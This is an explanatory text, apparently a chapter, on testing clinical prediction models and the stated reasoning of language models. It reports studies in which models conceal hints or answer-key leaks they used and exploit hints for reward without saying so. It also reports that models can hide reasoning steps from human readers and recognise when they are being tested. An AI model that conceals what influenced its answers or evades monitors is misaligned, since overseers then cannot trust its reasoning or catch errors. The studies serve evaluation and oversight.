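In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying the second version in *silent mode*, where it calculated scores but did not show them to staff. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston that had not adjusted the model to their own patients. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used the highest score from each hospitalisation, but fell to 0.62 when they checked scores throughout the stay against what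 happened in the following eight hours.

The first method makes the task easier. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but these stays are usually too short to leave much time for a false alarm, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. A hospital should expect about 6 false alerts for each correct one by the first method and about 24 by the second.

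Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later alert when the patient was about to develop sepsis. A local validation should therefore test the alert rules that staff will work with, as well as the model's scores.

By Epic's count, 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

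### Making a model abstain

NIST's knowledge limits principle requires a system to hold back outside its intended conditions. Developers can allow a model to abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to a person. Software can decide when to do this in several ways:

- *Fixed rules* apply conditions from the statement of intended use. The system might refuse to score a child or a patient whose blood test is missing.
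- *Confidence thresholds* withhold a verdict when the model's highest class probability is too low, for example below 0.9.
- *Distance checks* withhold a verdict when the input is too far from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the average training case and Σ records how the inputs vary together. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each normal for an adult, but this distance would flag the combination as unusual.

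Testers need two figures to judge the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 cases, raising the confidence threshold might have this effect:

| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 48 | 6% |
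| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The last row leaves staff to decide 500 cases themselves, although it looks safest. A model that answered only one easy case, and got it right, would have an error rate of zero, so the error rate can be misleading without the coverage figure.

The second Epic model has a fixed rule of this kind. On Epic's advice, the four health systems' study discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. The study then left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

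Testers can score a distance check on its own by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and using AUC to measure how well the distance separates them. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs they choose. A bird classifier that rejects every apple may still accept most photographs of a species missing from its training data, so a high score on apples is weak evidence that the check will detect unfamiliar birds.

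Abstention is least reliable when an input looks familiar but its relation to the outcome has changed. After training in hospital A, a model that relied only on the scanner would be 90% confident that every patient in hospital B was ill, and wrong about 70% of them. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would stop none of these errors. A distance check based on scanner type would not help either, because half of the training scans were portable.

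A two-sample test would detect the difference between these hospitals, because it compares many cases at once and a hospital with only portable scans is unlike hospital A. But it can miss a few strange cases among many ordinary ones. Rabanser and colleagues found shifts hard to detect when they affected only 10% of the images, and suggest that methods for spotting individual outliers may work better there. A hospital can use a two-sample test before release and an abstention rule for each patient afterwards, but it still needs local outcomes to find out whether the model's answers are correct for cases that pass both checks.

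## Testing a language model's account of its reasoning

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a reply in plain words, which is much easier than comparing data from two hospitals or having an expert interpret a saliency map. Many models now write out their reasons before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and they call models trained to write a long one *reasoning models*.

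A language model's stated reasoning is easy to obtain, and a doctor or a loan officer can read it without special training. But language models learn to produce text that people find convincing, so their reasoning will usually be plausible whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. The reasoning it writes before an answer can therefore affect that answer, whereas a saliency map has no effect on the classifier it describes. But everything in the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the reasoning may omit some of those influences.

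Training may do little to prevent this. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) points out that developers who reward a model only for correct final answers put no direct pressure on its reasoning to be faithful. He also cites Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that they often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and the models could still reach the right answers.

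Suppose a hospital gives a language model a written referral and asks whether the patient has pneumonia. The referral mentions a fever, a lung opacity and a portable scanner. The model answers yes and cites the fever and the opacity in its reasoning. A doctor can't tell from this whether the portable scanner also affected the answer. She could run a deletion test by removing the word "portable" and asking again. The usual test of stated reasoning adds a cue instead of removing one.

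### The hint test

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model's answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning for those questions and count how often it admits that the hint played a part.

In an invented example, a tester asks a model 200 questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 80 answers move to the hinted option. The model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 30 of those 80 cases, an admission rate of 37.5%. The tester leaves out the other 120 questions because the hint had no influence there to report.

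The test works because the tester knows something about the cause of the answer that she didn't learn from the model. If the model answers the same question differently once the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change, and reasoning that discusses only the subject of the question has left out that cause. The tester needs to see the model's full reasoning but doesn't need access to its weights.

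Some answers would have moved anyway, because many models give slightly different replies each time. These cases make the reasoning look worse than it is, since it can't admit an influence that didn't exist. A tester can estimate their number from answers that moved to options nobody hinted at. If each question has m options,

corrected rate = A / ( H − O/(m − 2) )

where A is the number of admissions, H is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, and O is the number that moved to any other option. Suppose the questions have four options and 20 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 10 per option, so about 10 of the 80 moves to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The corrected rate is 30/70, or 43%.

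This assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful if one wrong answer is especially tempting. It also assumes that the hint doesn't draw answers that would otherwise have moved to another option. The tester can avoid both assumptions by asking every question a second time without the hint and counting how many answers move to the option she was going to hint at.

A high admission rate can also mislead. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of the 80 cases where the answer changed and in 45 of the 120 where it didn't, the rate is 37.5% in both groups, so a mention is no evidence that the hint mattered. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) allowed for false positives and still found that reasoning models described such cues significantly better than other language models did.

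### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

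In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of a more honest account. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning generally mentioned using them in fewer than 2% of cases.

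*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Young used 498 questions from two standard collections, one of graduate-level science questions, and adapted Anthropic's six hints. Five added text to the prompt and together changed 10,276 answers. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis because it rarely changed an answer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on each hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

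DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's 2026 study, but the difference doesn't show that models became more likely to admit using hints. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge counted a broader range of statements as admissions, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The admission rate a developer reports therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

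The choice of judge matters a great deal even within one study. Young also scored every case with a keyword search, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the search found nothing.

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Rate by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
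| Hidden data labels this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is the hint that models acknowledge most according to the keyword search, but one of those they most often conceal according to Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search counts any sentence that says what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning actually depended on the professor. A chain of thought can mention the professor in passing and then give a different justification. Young compared the two judges with each other but not with human readers, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

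Model size explained very little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A tester can't assume that a larger model, or a new model from a familiar developer, will be more candid than the last one she tested.

The hints in these studies nearly always point to a wrong answer, so the results may overstate how often models acknowledge what influences their answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint creates a conflict with the model's own working that its reasoning can address. Shortcuts are more like helpful hints, because they usually lead to the right answer on the data where the model learned them. A model might therefore do well on the hint test without mentioning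 a shortcut it routinely uses.

A hospital can make the test more relevant by using cues that occur in its own records. It could add a line to 200 referrals saying that the previous doctor suspected heart failure, and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges that line when the diagnosis changes. This costs little, as Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 cases.

### Reasoning that never reaches the reader

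Many products show users the final answer and hide the reasoning. To find out what such users miss, Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the words appeared in these places:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
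| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence. The most extreme example was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which used hint-related words in its reasoning in 93% of cases but never in its answers.

In his first paper, Young describes this gap as suppression, but a visible answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and may omit the hint for that reason alone. His second paper suggests that the gap is a by-product of training, not deliberate deception. The search was also rough, because it looked for words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and it missed paraphrases.

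Whatever the cause, a hospital that wants to check a model's reasons should ask its supplier for the full reasoning and test that, because an explanation in the final answer may leave out points that are explicit in the reasoning.

### Whether silence makes an explanation false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test labels an explanation unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model's answer results from a vast number of calculations, and any readable account must leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the professor may still correctly describe other things that shaped the answer.

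They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the same chains. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the answer depended on the reasoning. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting it changed for 60%. The other test alters the model's weights so that it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning, and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

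Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question many times to see whether a hint that one chain of thought omitted would turn up in another. If n samples follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 20 samples follow the hint and 4 mention it, the chance is 20% for one sample and 72% for five. With the professor hint, one model's score came close to 90% at 16 samples. With hints hidden in data labels or in marks beside the options, extra samples made little difference.

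The 90% figure doesn't show that any single chain of thought is likely to mention the hint. If each had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one mention. A doctor sees only the chain of thought that came with her patient's diagnosis, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. Repeated sampling is more useful to a tester, who can ask the same question 16 times and read every reply for cues she hadn't thought of.

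Their last experiment separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that bypasses it. Some chains of thought carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion might write a one-sided argument for option C, then choose C because of that argument. Such reasoning does contribute to the answer, so calling it unfaithful may be too strong. But a tester looking for a shortcut needs to know that the professor's opinion influenced the model, and she can't learn that from this reasoning.

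Developers may be able to train models to disclose more of what influences their answers. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training reward intended to make reasoning more faithful, and gives examples from four kinds of hint. In one example, the model has to find the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips. The right answer is 15/64, or about 0.234, but data attached to the question lists 0.246. Models trained with the new reward tend to write that the data points to a different answer, while models trained with an older reward adopt the hinted answer and justify it as if they had worked it out themselves. The examples were chosen to illustrate this difference, so they don't show how often it occurs. In all of them, the model trained with the new reward still gives the wrong answer, but its disclosure lets a reader catch the error.

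### Monitorability

Some people read a model's reasoning to notice when the model is about to do something wrong, and they don't need a full account of what causes its behavior. *Monitorability* is how well a reader, or a program that reads on people's behalf, can notice such cases from the reasoning.

Suppose the model that drafts discharge summaries writes in its reasoning that it will drop one drug to keep the letter short. A monitor can stop the letter, even if that sentence poorly describes what happened inside the model. Baker and colleagues have argued that reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. Conversely, Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor, because their reasoning omits key factors.

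A model's reasoning may become harder to monitor as the model changes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Roger and Greenblatt had earlier shown that language models can encode steps of their reasoning in text in a way that a human reader can't see. An organisation that relies on a monitor should repeat its tests with every new version of the model. It can plant faults in some tasks, such as an instruction to leave out a drug, and count how many the monitor catches from the reasoning alone.

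### What internal methods read

If a model's words can't be trusted, testers with white-box access can examine its internal activity instead. At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers represents the text so far. Researchers have several ways of reading these numbers:

- *Gradients* score each word of the input, much as they score each pixel in a saliency map. *Relevance patching* modifies the calculation to give a better estimate of each word's contribution.
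- The *logit lens* treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the words the model would favour at that point.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ, where h is the list of numbers, each dⱼ is a feature and nearly all the amounts aⱼ are zero. Other software then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, for example "car brands".
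- A *circuit* is a map of how features in one layer affect features in later layers and, eventually, the answer.
- A *steering vector* is a direction in the numbers that corresponds to a concept such as gender. Adding it to the model's activity strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept.

A label such as "car brands" is a hypothesis that needs testing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A unit inside the model that responds to doctors will also respond to men. If it leads the model to choose a masculine word, a tester can't tell from these data whether the model is inferring gender from a profession, which would be a bias, or recording that the person is a man. To find out, the tester has to try sentences about female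 doctors and about men in other jobs.

Labels can also stop being accurate in a new setting. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues on a feature linked to a model's refusals of improper requests. Sparse autoencoders trained on conversations found the feature, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. An internal explanation can therefore have the same weakness as the model it explains, since both depend on the data they were built from.

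### Pando: questioning against internal methods

Demonstrations of internal methods often don't compare them with simply asking the model. A tool may therefore appear to uncover a hidden rule that the tester could have learned by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a planted-fault test designed to separate what a tool uncovers from what the model would reveal if asked.

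The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request broke a policy. Every case had ten named facts, five numerical and five with two possible values. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten facts. A simple rule might be to buy any used car and no new one. The researchers kept a copy only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new cases.

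A third of the copies learned to give a truthful explanation along with the decision. Another third learned to explain a false rule that used none of the facts in the real one, and the rest had no training in explanation. The test then ran as follows:

1. The model decides ten randomly chosen cases.
2. GPT-5.1, a language model acting as the investigator, reads the ten cases and decisions and writes down what it thinks the rule is. In some runs it also gets the model's own explanation or the output of one internal tool.
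3. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applies that rule to 90 other cases.
4. The researchers count how many of the model's real decisions the rule predicts.

The researchers obtained an explanation by starting the model's reply with its own decision and the word "because", then letting the model continue. The table shows the average percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| What the investigator received | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
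|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also a circuit | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any method that examines its internals when the model's explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuits, which are among the field's best-known tools, gave no reliable benefit.

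False explanations lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The investigator also had ten real decisions to compare them with, and could easily discard an explanation that contradicted those decisions. Testers can do the same with any model by treating its stated reason as a hypothesis, using it to predict new decisions, and rejecting it if the predictions fail.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

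gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of ten decisions, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already knows X, D and V. If a truthful explanation has already revealed the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 in natural units of information, the gain can't exceed 5 points, however skilled the investigator is.

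Accuracy understates how useful gradients are for finding shortcuts. To predict a decision, the investigator needs the exact thresholds in the rule, such as a price of $20,000, but a tester looking for a shortcut mainly wants to know which facts the model uses. Zhong and colleagues scored this separately with F1, which combines the share of named facts that are in the rule with the share of the rule's facts that the investigator named. For models with no trained explanation, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%. On the hardest rules, which used four facts, 81% of the facts the investigator named with relevance patching were correct, but it named only 46% of the facts in the rules.

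The other tools seem to have failed because their output reflected the subject of the case instead of the decision. In one example, the model's rule was to buy used cars, and relevance patching gave its highest score to the car's condition. Sparse autoencoder features labeled as being about BMWs and vehicle safety were strongly active, but they would be for a case about a BMW under any rule. Across 80 of the car models, whether a fact was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

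### How far the result carries over

Gemma-2-2B is very small by current standards, and the rules planted in it are much simpler than most of what a large model learns. Zhong and colleagues regard this as a strength, arguing that a tool that can't find a rule with four named inputs in a small model is unlikely to find a hidden tendency in a large one.

That argument counters the claim that the tools already work everywhere, but a test that is easy in general can still be unsuitable for a particular tool. Pando tests whether a tool can identify which of ten labelled facts matter, which is exactly the kind of task gradients are suited to. Sparse autoencoders are meant for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, which Pando doesn't test. Researchers had also trained the autoencoders on the original Gemma model, before fine-tuning added the rules. Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce this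 mismatch by mixing general text into the fine-tuning, but the results hardly changed. A larger model might still represent its concepts more clearly, or have rules that are harder to separate from everything else it has learned.

Gradients also help more when the investigator sees fewer decisions. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points for models whose explanations were missing or false, and this advantage shrank as the number of decisions rose. A better analysis of the same ten decisions can help almost as much as gradients. An ordinary program that searched for decision trees consistent with those decisions, without looking inside the model, scored 77.1% for models with no trained explanation and 78.5% for those with false ones, close to relevance patching. The search relied on the rule being a tree, which a real tester wouldn't know. Still, a tester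 who can easily query a model should probably start by collecting more decisions.

Pando's comparison of internal tools with questioning the model is the part that most deserves copying. A supplier who says that an internal tool revealed a model's hidden behaviour should show that asking the model, or studying its answers, would not have revealed it.

### Bias that a standard test missed

Steering vectors, which Pando did not include, gave more encouraging results in another study. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) used them to check whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race. The usual black-box test changes "male" to "female" in an application and compares the answers. It can miss bias triggered by subtler signs of gender, such as a name or writing style.

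Their method adapts TCAV, the concept test for image classifiers, to language models. To find the direction for gender, the researchers ran each model on sentences containing gendered language and stereotypes. They then removed explicit mentions of gender from the test cases and changed the model's internal numbers directly:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h is the original list of numbers and v is the steering vector. The term ρv̂ is the amount of gender signal already present, so subtracting it makes the case neutral. The tester then varies λ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end. Suppose a model's predicted chance that an applicant is a bad credit risk is 45% at −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1. The slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. It would be about zero if gender didn't affect the prediction.

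Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In university admissions and medical questions, steering and the standard test both found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering doesn't indicate bias everywhere. The two methods gave different results for credit scoring and criminal trials. In the trial task, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, in either African American dialect or mainstream English.

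The table gives four of the results in percentage points. For credit, a negative figure means the model judged women to be bad risks less often than men. For trials, a positive figure means it convicted Black defendants more often than White ones. The steering column has two figures because the researchers derived vectors from two sets of texts.

| Model and task | Standard input test | Steering | Alternative input test |
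|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, credit | −0.7 | −5.1, −4.8 | −4.3 (strongly gendered names) |
| Fin-Llama3, credit | +1.1 | −3.7, −2.2 | −1.8 (strongly gendered names) |
| Llama-3.1, convictions | −1.4 | +3.2, +2.7 | −14.4 (race stated) |
| Saul-7B, convictions | +2.9 | +19.7, +4.6 | −14.7 (race stated) |

Steering slopes and differences between groups aren't on exactly the same scale, so their signs are easier to compare than their sizes. The evidence for steering is good on credit applications. The standard test found almost no gender bias in Llama-3.1, while steering suggested a substantial one. The researchers then replaced the applicant's stated gender with a name, and when the names belonged almost entirely to one sex, a bias appeared in the direction steering had indicated. Black-box testing could therefore find this bias, but only with the right inputs, and the steering result was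 a good reason to look for them.

The names test also has a drawback, because adding a name changed how much the models relied on other facts, such as employment and savings. The change was as large as 0.07 on a scale where 1 means that a fact explains all the variation in the output. Steering changed this reliance by no more than 0.01, so it came closer to altering gender alone.

The trial results are harder to trust. Steering towards the concept of a Black speaker raised conviction rates, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered them sharply. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that their two steering vectors nearly always agree, while the two input tests often don't. The vectors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can share the same error. They also differ by a factor of four for Saul-7B, a model made for legal work. The steering and input results may conflict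 because a model has learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race but is less careful when only the dialect suggests it. Another explanation, from Cyberey and colleagues, is that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label.

Before using such a model on real cases, a tester would have to find out which result applies to those cases by trying matched statements that differ in dialect and resemble what the model will read. Steering can't replace this test because it doesn't identify the words in a real document that would trigger the bias. Like TCAV, it tests only the concepts the tester chooses.

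## Testing whether a language model has understood its situation

A language model's reasoning can be faithful and logically sound and still lead to a harmful answer if the model has misread its situation. Suppose a nurse on a children's ward asks a hospital's model for the usual dose of a painkiller. The model assumes the patient is an adult, applies the right guideline for adults and does the arithmetic correctly. A reviewer who checked each step would find no error, because the mistake is an unstated assumption.

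A model can misread who is asking, what the answer is for, or whether its actions have real effects. For example, a question about a drug's maximum dose may come from a pharmacist checking a prescription or a student revising for an exam.

### Changing one fact at a time

The *paired-context test* gives a model two versions of a request that differ in one fact. Some pairs differ in a relevant fact, such as whether the patient is 4 or 40 years old, which should change the dose. Others differ in an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's name, which should not. The tester needs to know the right answer to every version. The model passes a relevant pair only if it gets both versions right.

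Suppose the hospital's model handles 70 of 100 relevant pairs correctly and wrongly changes its answer in 15 of 100 irrelevant pairs. The table compares it with two useless models.

| Model | Relevant pairs handled properly | Irrelevant pairs wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's model | 70 | 15 |
| Gives every patient the same dose | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the dose after any edit | up to 100 | 100 |

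Either rate alone could make a useless model look perfect. Subtracting the second from the first gives 55 for the hospital's model and at most 0 for the others. The hospital still needs both rates, because a model that scored 55 and 0 would have the same difference but mishandle 45 relevant pairs instead of 30, and missing a child's age is probably the more dangerous error.

Which facts are relevant depends on the question. A patient's sex shouldn't affect the treatment of a broken finger, but it does affect the likely causes of abdominal pain.

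### What paired tests have found

Relevant pairs are hard to write, because the changed fact has to make a different answer correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, produced 5,383 of them, covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case, which is a typical description of a disease, and a trap case. The trap case keeps most of the description but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so the rival becomes the right diagnosis. Their main measure is

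bias trap rate = T / C

where C is the number of control cases that the model diagnoses correctly, and T is the number of those for which it gives the trap case the same diagnosis. If a model gets 80 of 100 control cases right and repeats the old diagnosis in 32 of the matching trap cases, its rate is 40%.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems, including general models, medical models and two agents. They report that the leading models diagnosed the control cases accurately but often fell into the traps. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning did not mention the decisive symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away.

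These rates don't estimate how often a model misdiagnoses ordinary patients, because the researchers chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely. Some pairs may also be faulty. Four doctors checked a sample of 1,500 and passed 96.1%. If the unchecked pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty.

Software can make many more pairs when it only has to replace a value. *DeVisE* (2025) describes 166,731 altered hospital notes, each with one fact changed, such as the patient's age or blood pressure. Vital signs take values from five levels of severity, so a tester can check whether a model's answer becomes more urgent as the patient's oxygen level falls.

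*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) requires the model to find the relevant fact itself. One model had answered that a patient needed 1,500 units of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers asked it for the smallest realistic change to the question that would make 3,000 units correct. It changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, then answered the new question with 3,000 units. This shows that the model's answer depends on the patient's weight, but a model that used the wrong dose per kilogram could also pass, so a doctor still has to check the doses.

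Pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail also need comparing with pairs that differ only in wording, because language models often change their answers after any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender and reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence that gender mattered.

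The rewording should alter about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On the question of whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when researchers reworded 5% of the text and 14% when they reworded 60%. Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to an earlier study, which had reported that models' medical advice depended on patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than rewording did, and all five concerned colourful language, not gender.

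That doesn't prove that gender had no effect. There were only 100 cases, and rewording a medical description can change its meaning slightly, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. The method can detect large effects, though. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

Yang and colleagues also found a small bias outside medicine. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's wording from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would turn a 50% prediction into 38%. Few predictions were that close to 50%, so changing the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did. Counting changed answers can therefore miss a consistent bias, and a tester who can see the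 model's probabilities should compare those too.

In the invented example, the 15 wrongly changed answers are little evidence that patients' names affect the model's advice if rewording alone changes 14. This should not reassure the hospital, because a model that changes its advice when a doctor rephrases a sentence is unreliable whatever the cause.

Some pairs have no right answer until the tester says what the answer is for. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) starts from 284 questions that compare treatments, each with evidence from clinical trials. It replaces the treatment with an invented word, another medical term, a non-medical term or a poison. Suppose that, in the altered evidence, a poison lowers blood pressure. "Lower" is the right answer for someone testing whether the model can read a study, but a dangerous one for someone choosing a treatment. A tester can state each purpose in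 turn and check whether the answer changes.

### Finding the words that matter

Paired tests cover only the facts that a tester thinks to change. *Token-sensitivity analysis* works through the whole request, one word or other small piece of text (a *token*) at a time. It needs only black-box access. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, describe a version that works as follows:

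1. Ask the model the same question many times, for example 40, to see how much its answers vary by themselves.
2. Replace one word with a close synonym and collect another 40 answers.
3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two answers giving the same advice in different words end up close together.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
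5. Repeat this with other synonyms and average the distances, then move on to the next word.

The distance is

E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an answer from the first set and one from the second, B is the average distance within the first set, and C is the average within the second. If the synonym makes no difference, all three averages are about the same and E is close to 0. If A is 0.30 and both B and C are 0.20, E is 0.20. To find out whether chance could explain a result, software repeatedly shuffles the 80 answers, divides them into two random sets and counts how often the distance is at least as large.

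In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for legal advice about an alleged crime. The model's answer depended mainly on the crime for one request, but for another it depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could follow up with a paired test that changes only the name.

Rauba and colleagues offered these examples as illustrations and had no known right answers to check the scores against. They also found that the scores differed widely between models. The rank correlation between the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, where 1 would mean that the scores put the words in the same order for both models.

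The number of answers needed rises quickly with the length of the request. With 100 different words, three synonyms for each and 40 answers per synonym, the tester needs 12,000 answers as well as the original 40. About five of the 100 words would also appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

A model can use a fact even if the word that expresses it gets a low score. Replacing "child" with "youngster" doesn't change the patient's age, so the dose should stay the same and the word should score near zero. To find out whether the model uses age, the tester has to replace "child" with "adult". Token-sensitivity analysis is better at finding words that wrongly affect the output than at confirming that the model uses the relevant facts.

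### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this *evaluation awareness*.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested is to read its stated reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. But stated reasoning can leave things out, so researchers also examine the model's internal activity. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a paragraph of ordinary text, which may mention a test when the stated reasoning doesn't. Another tool measures how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually precedes a particular word, such as "probably".

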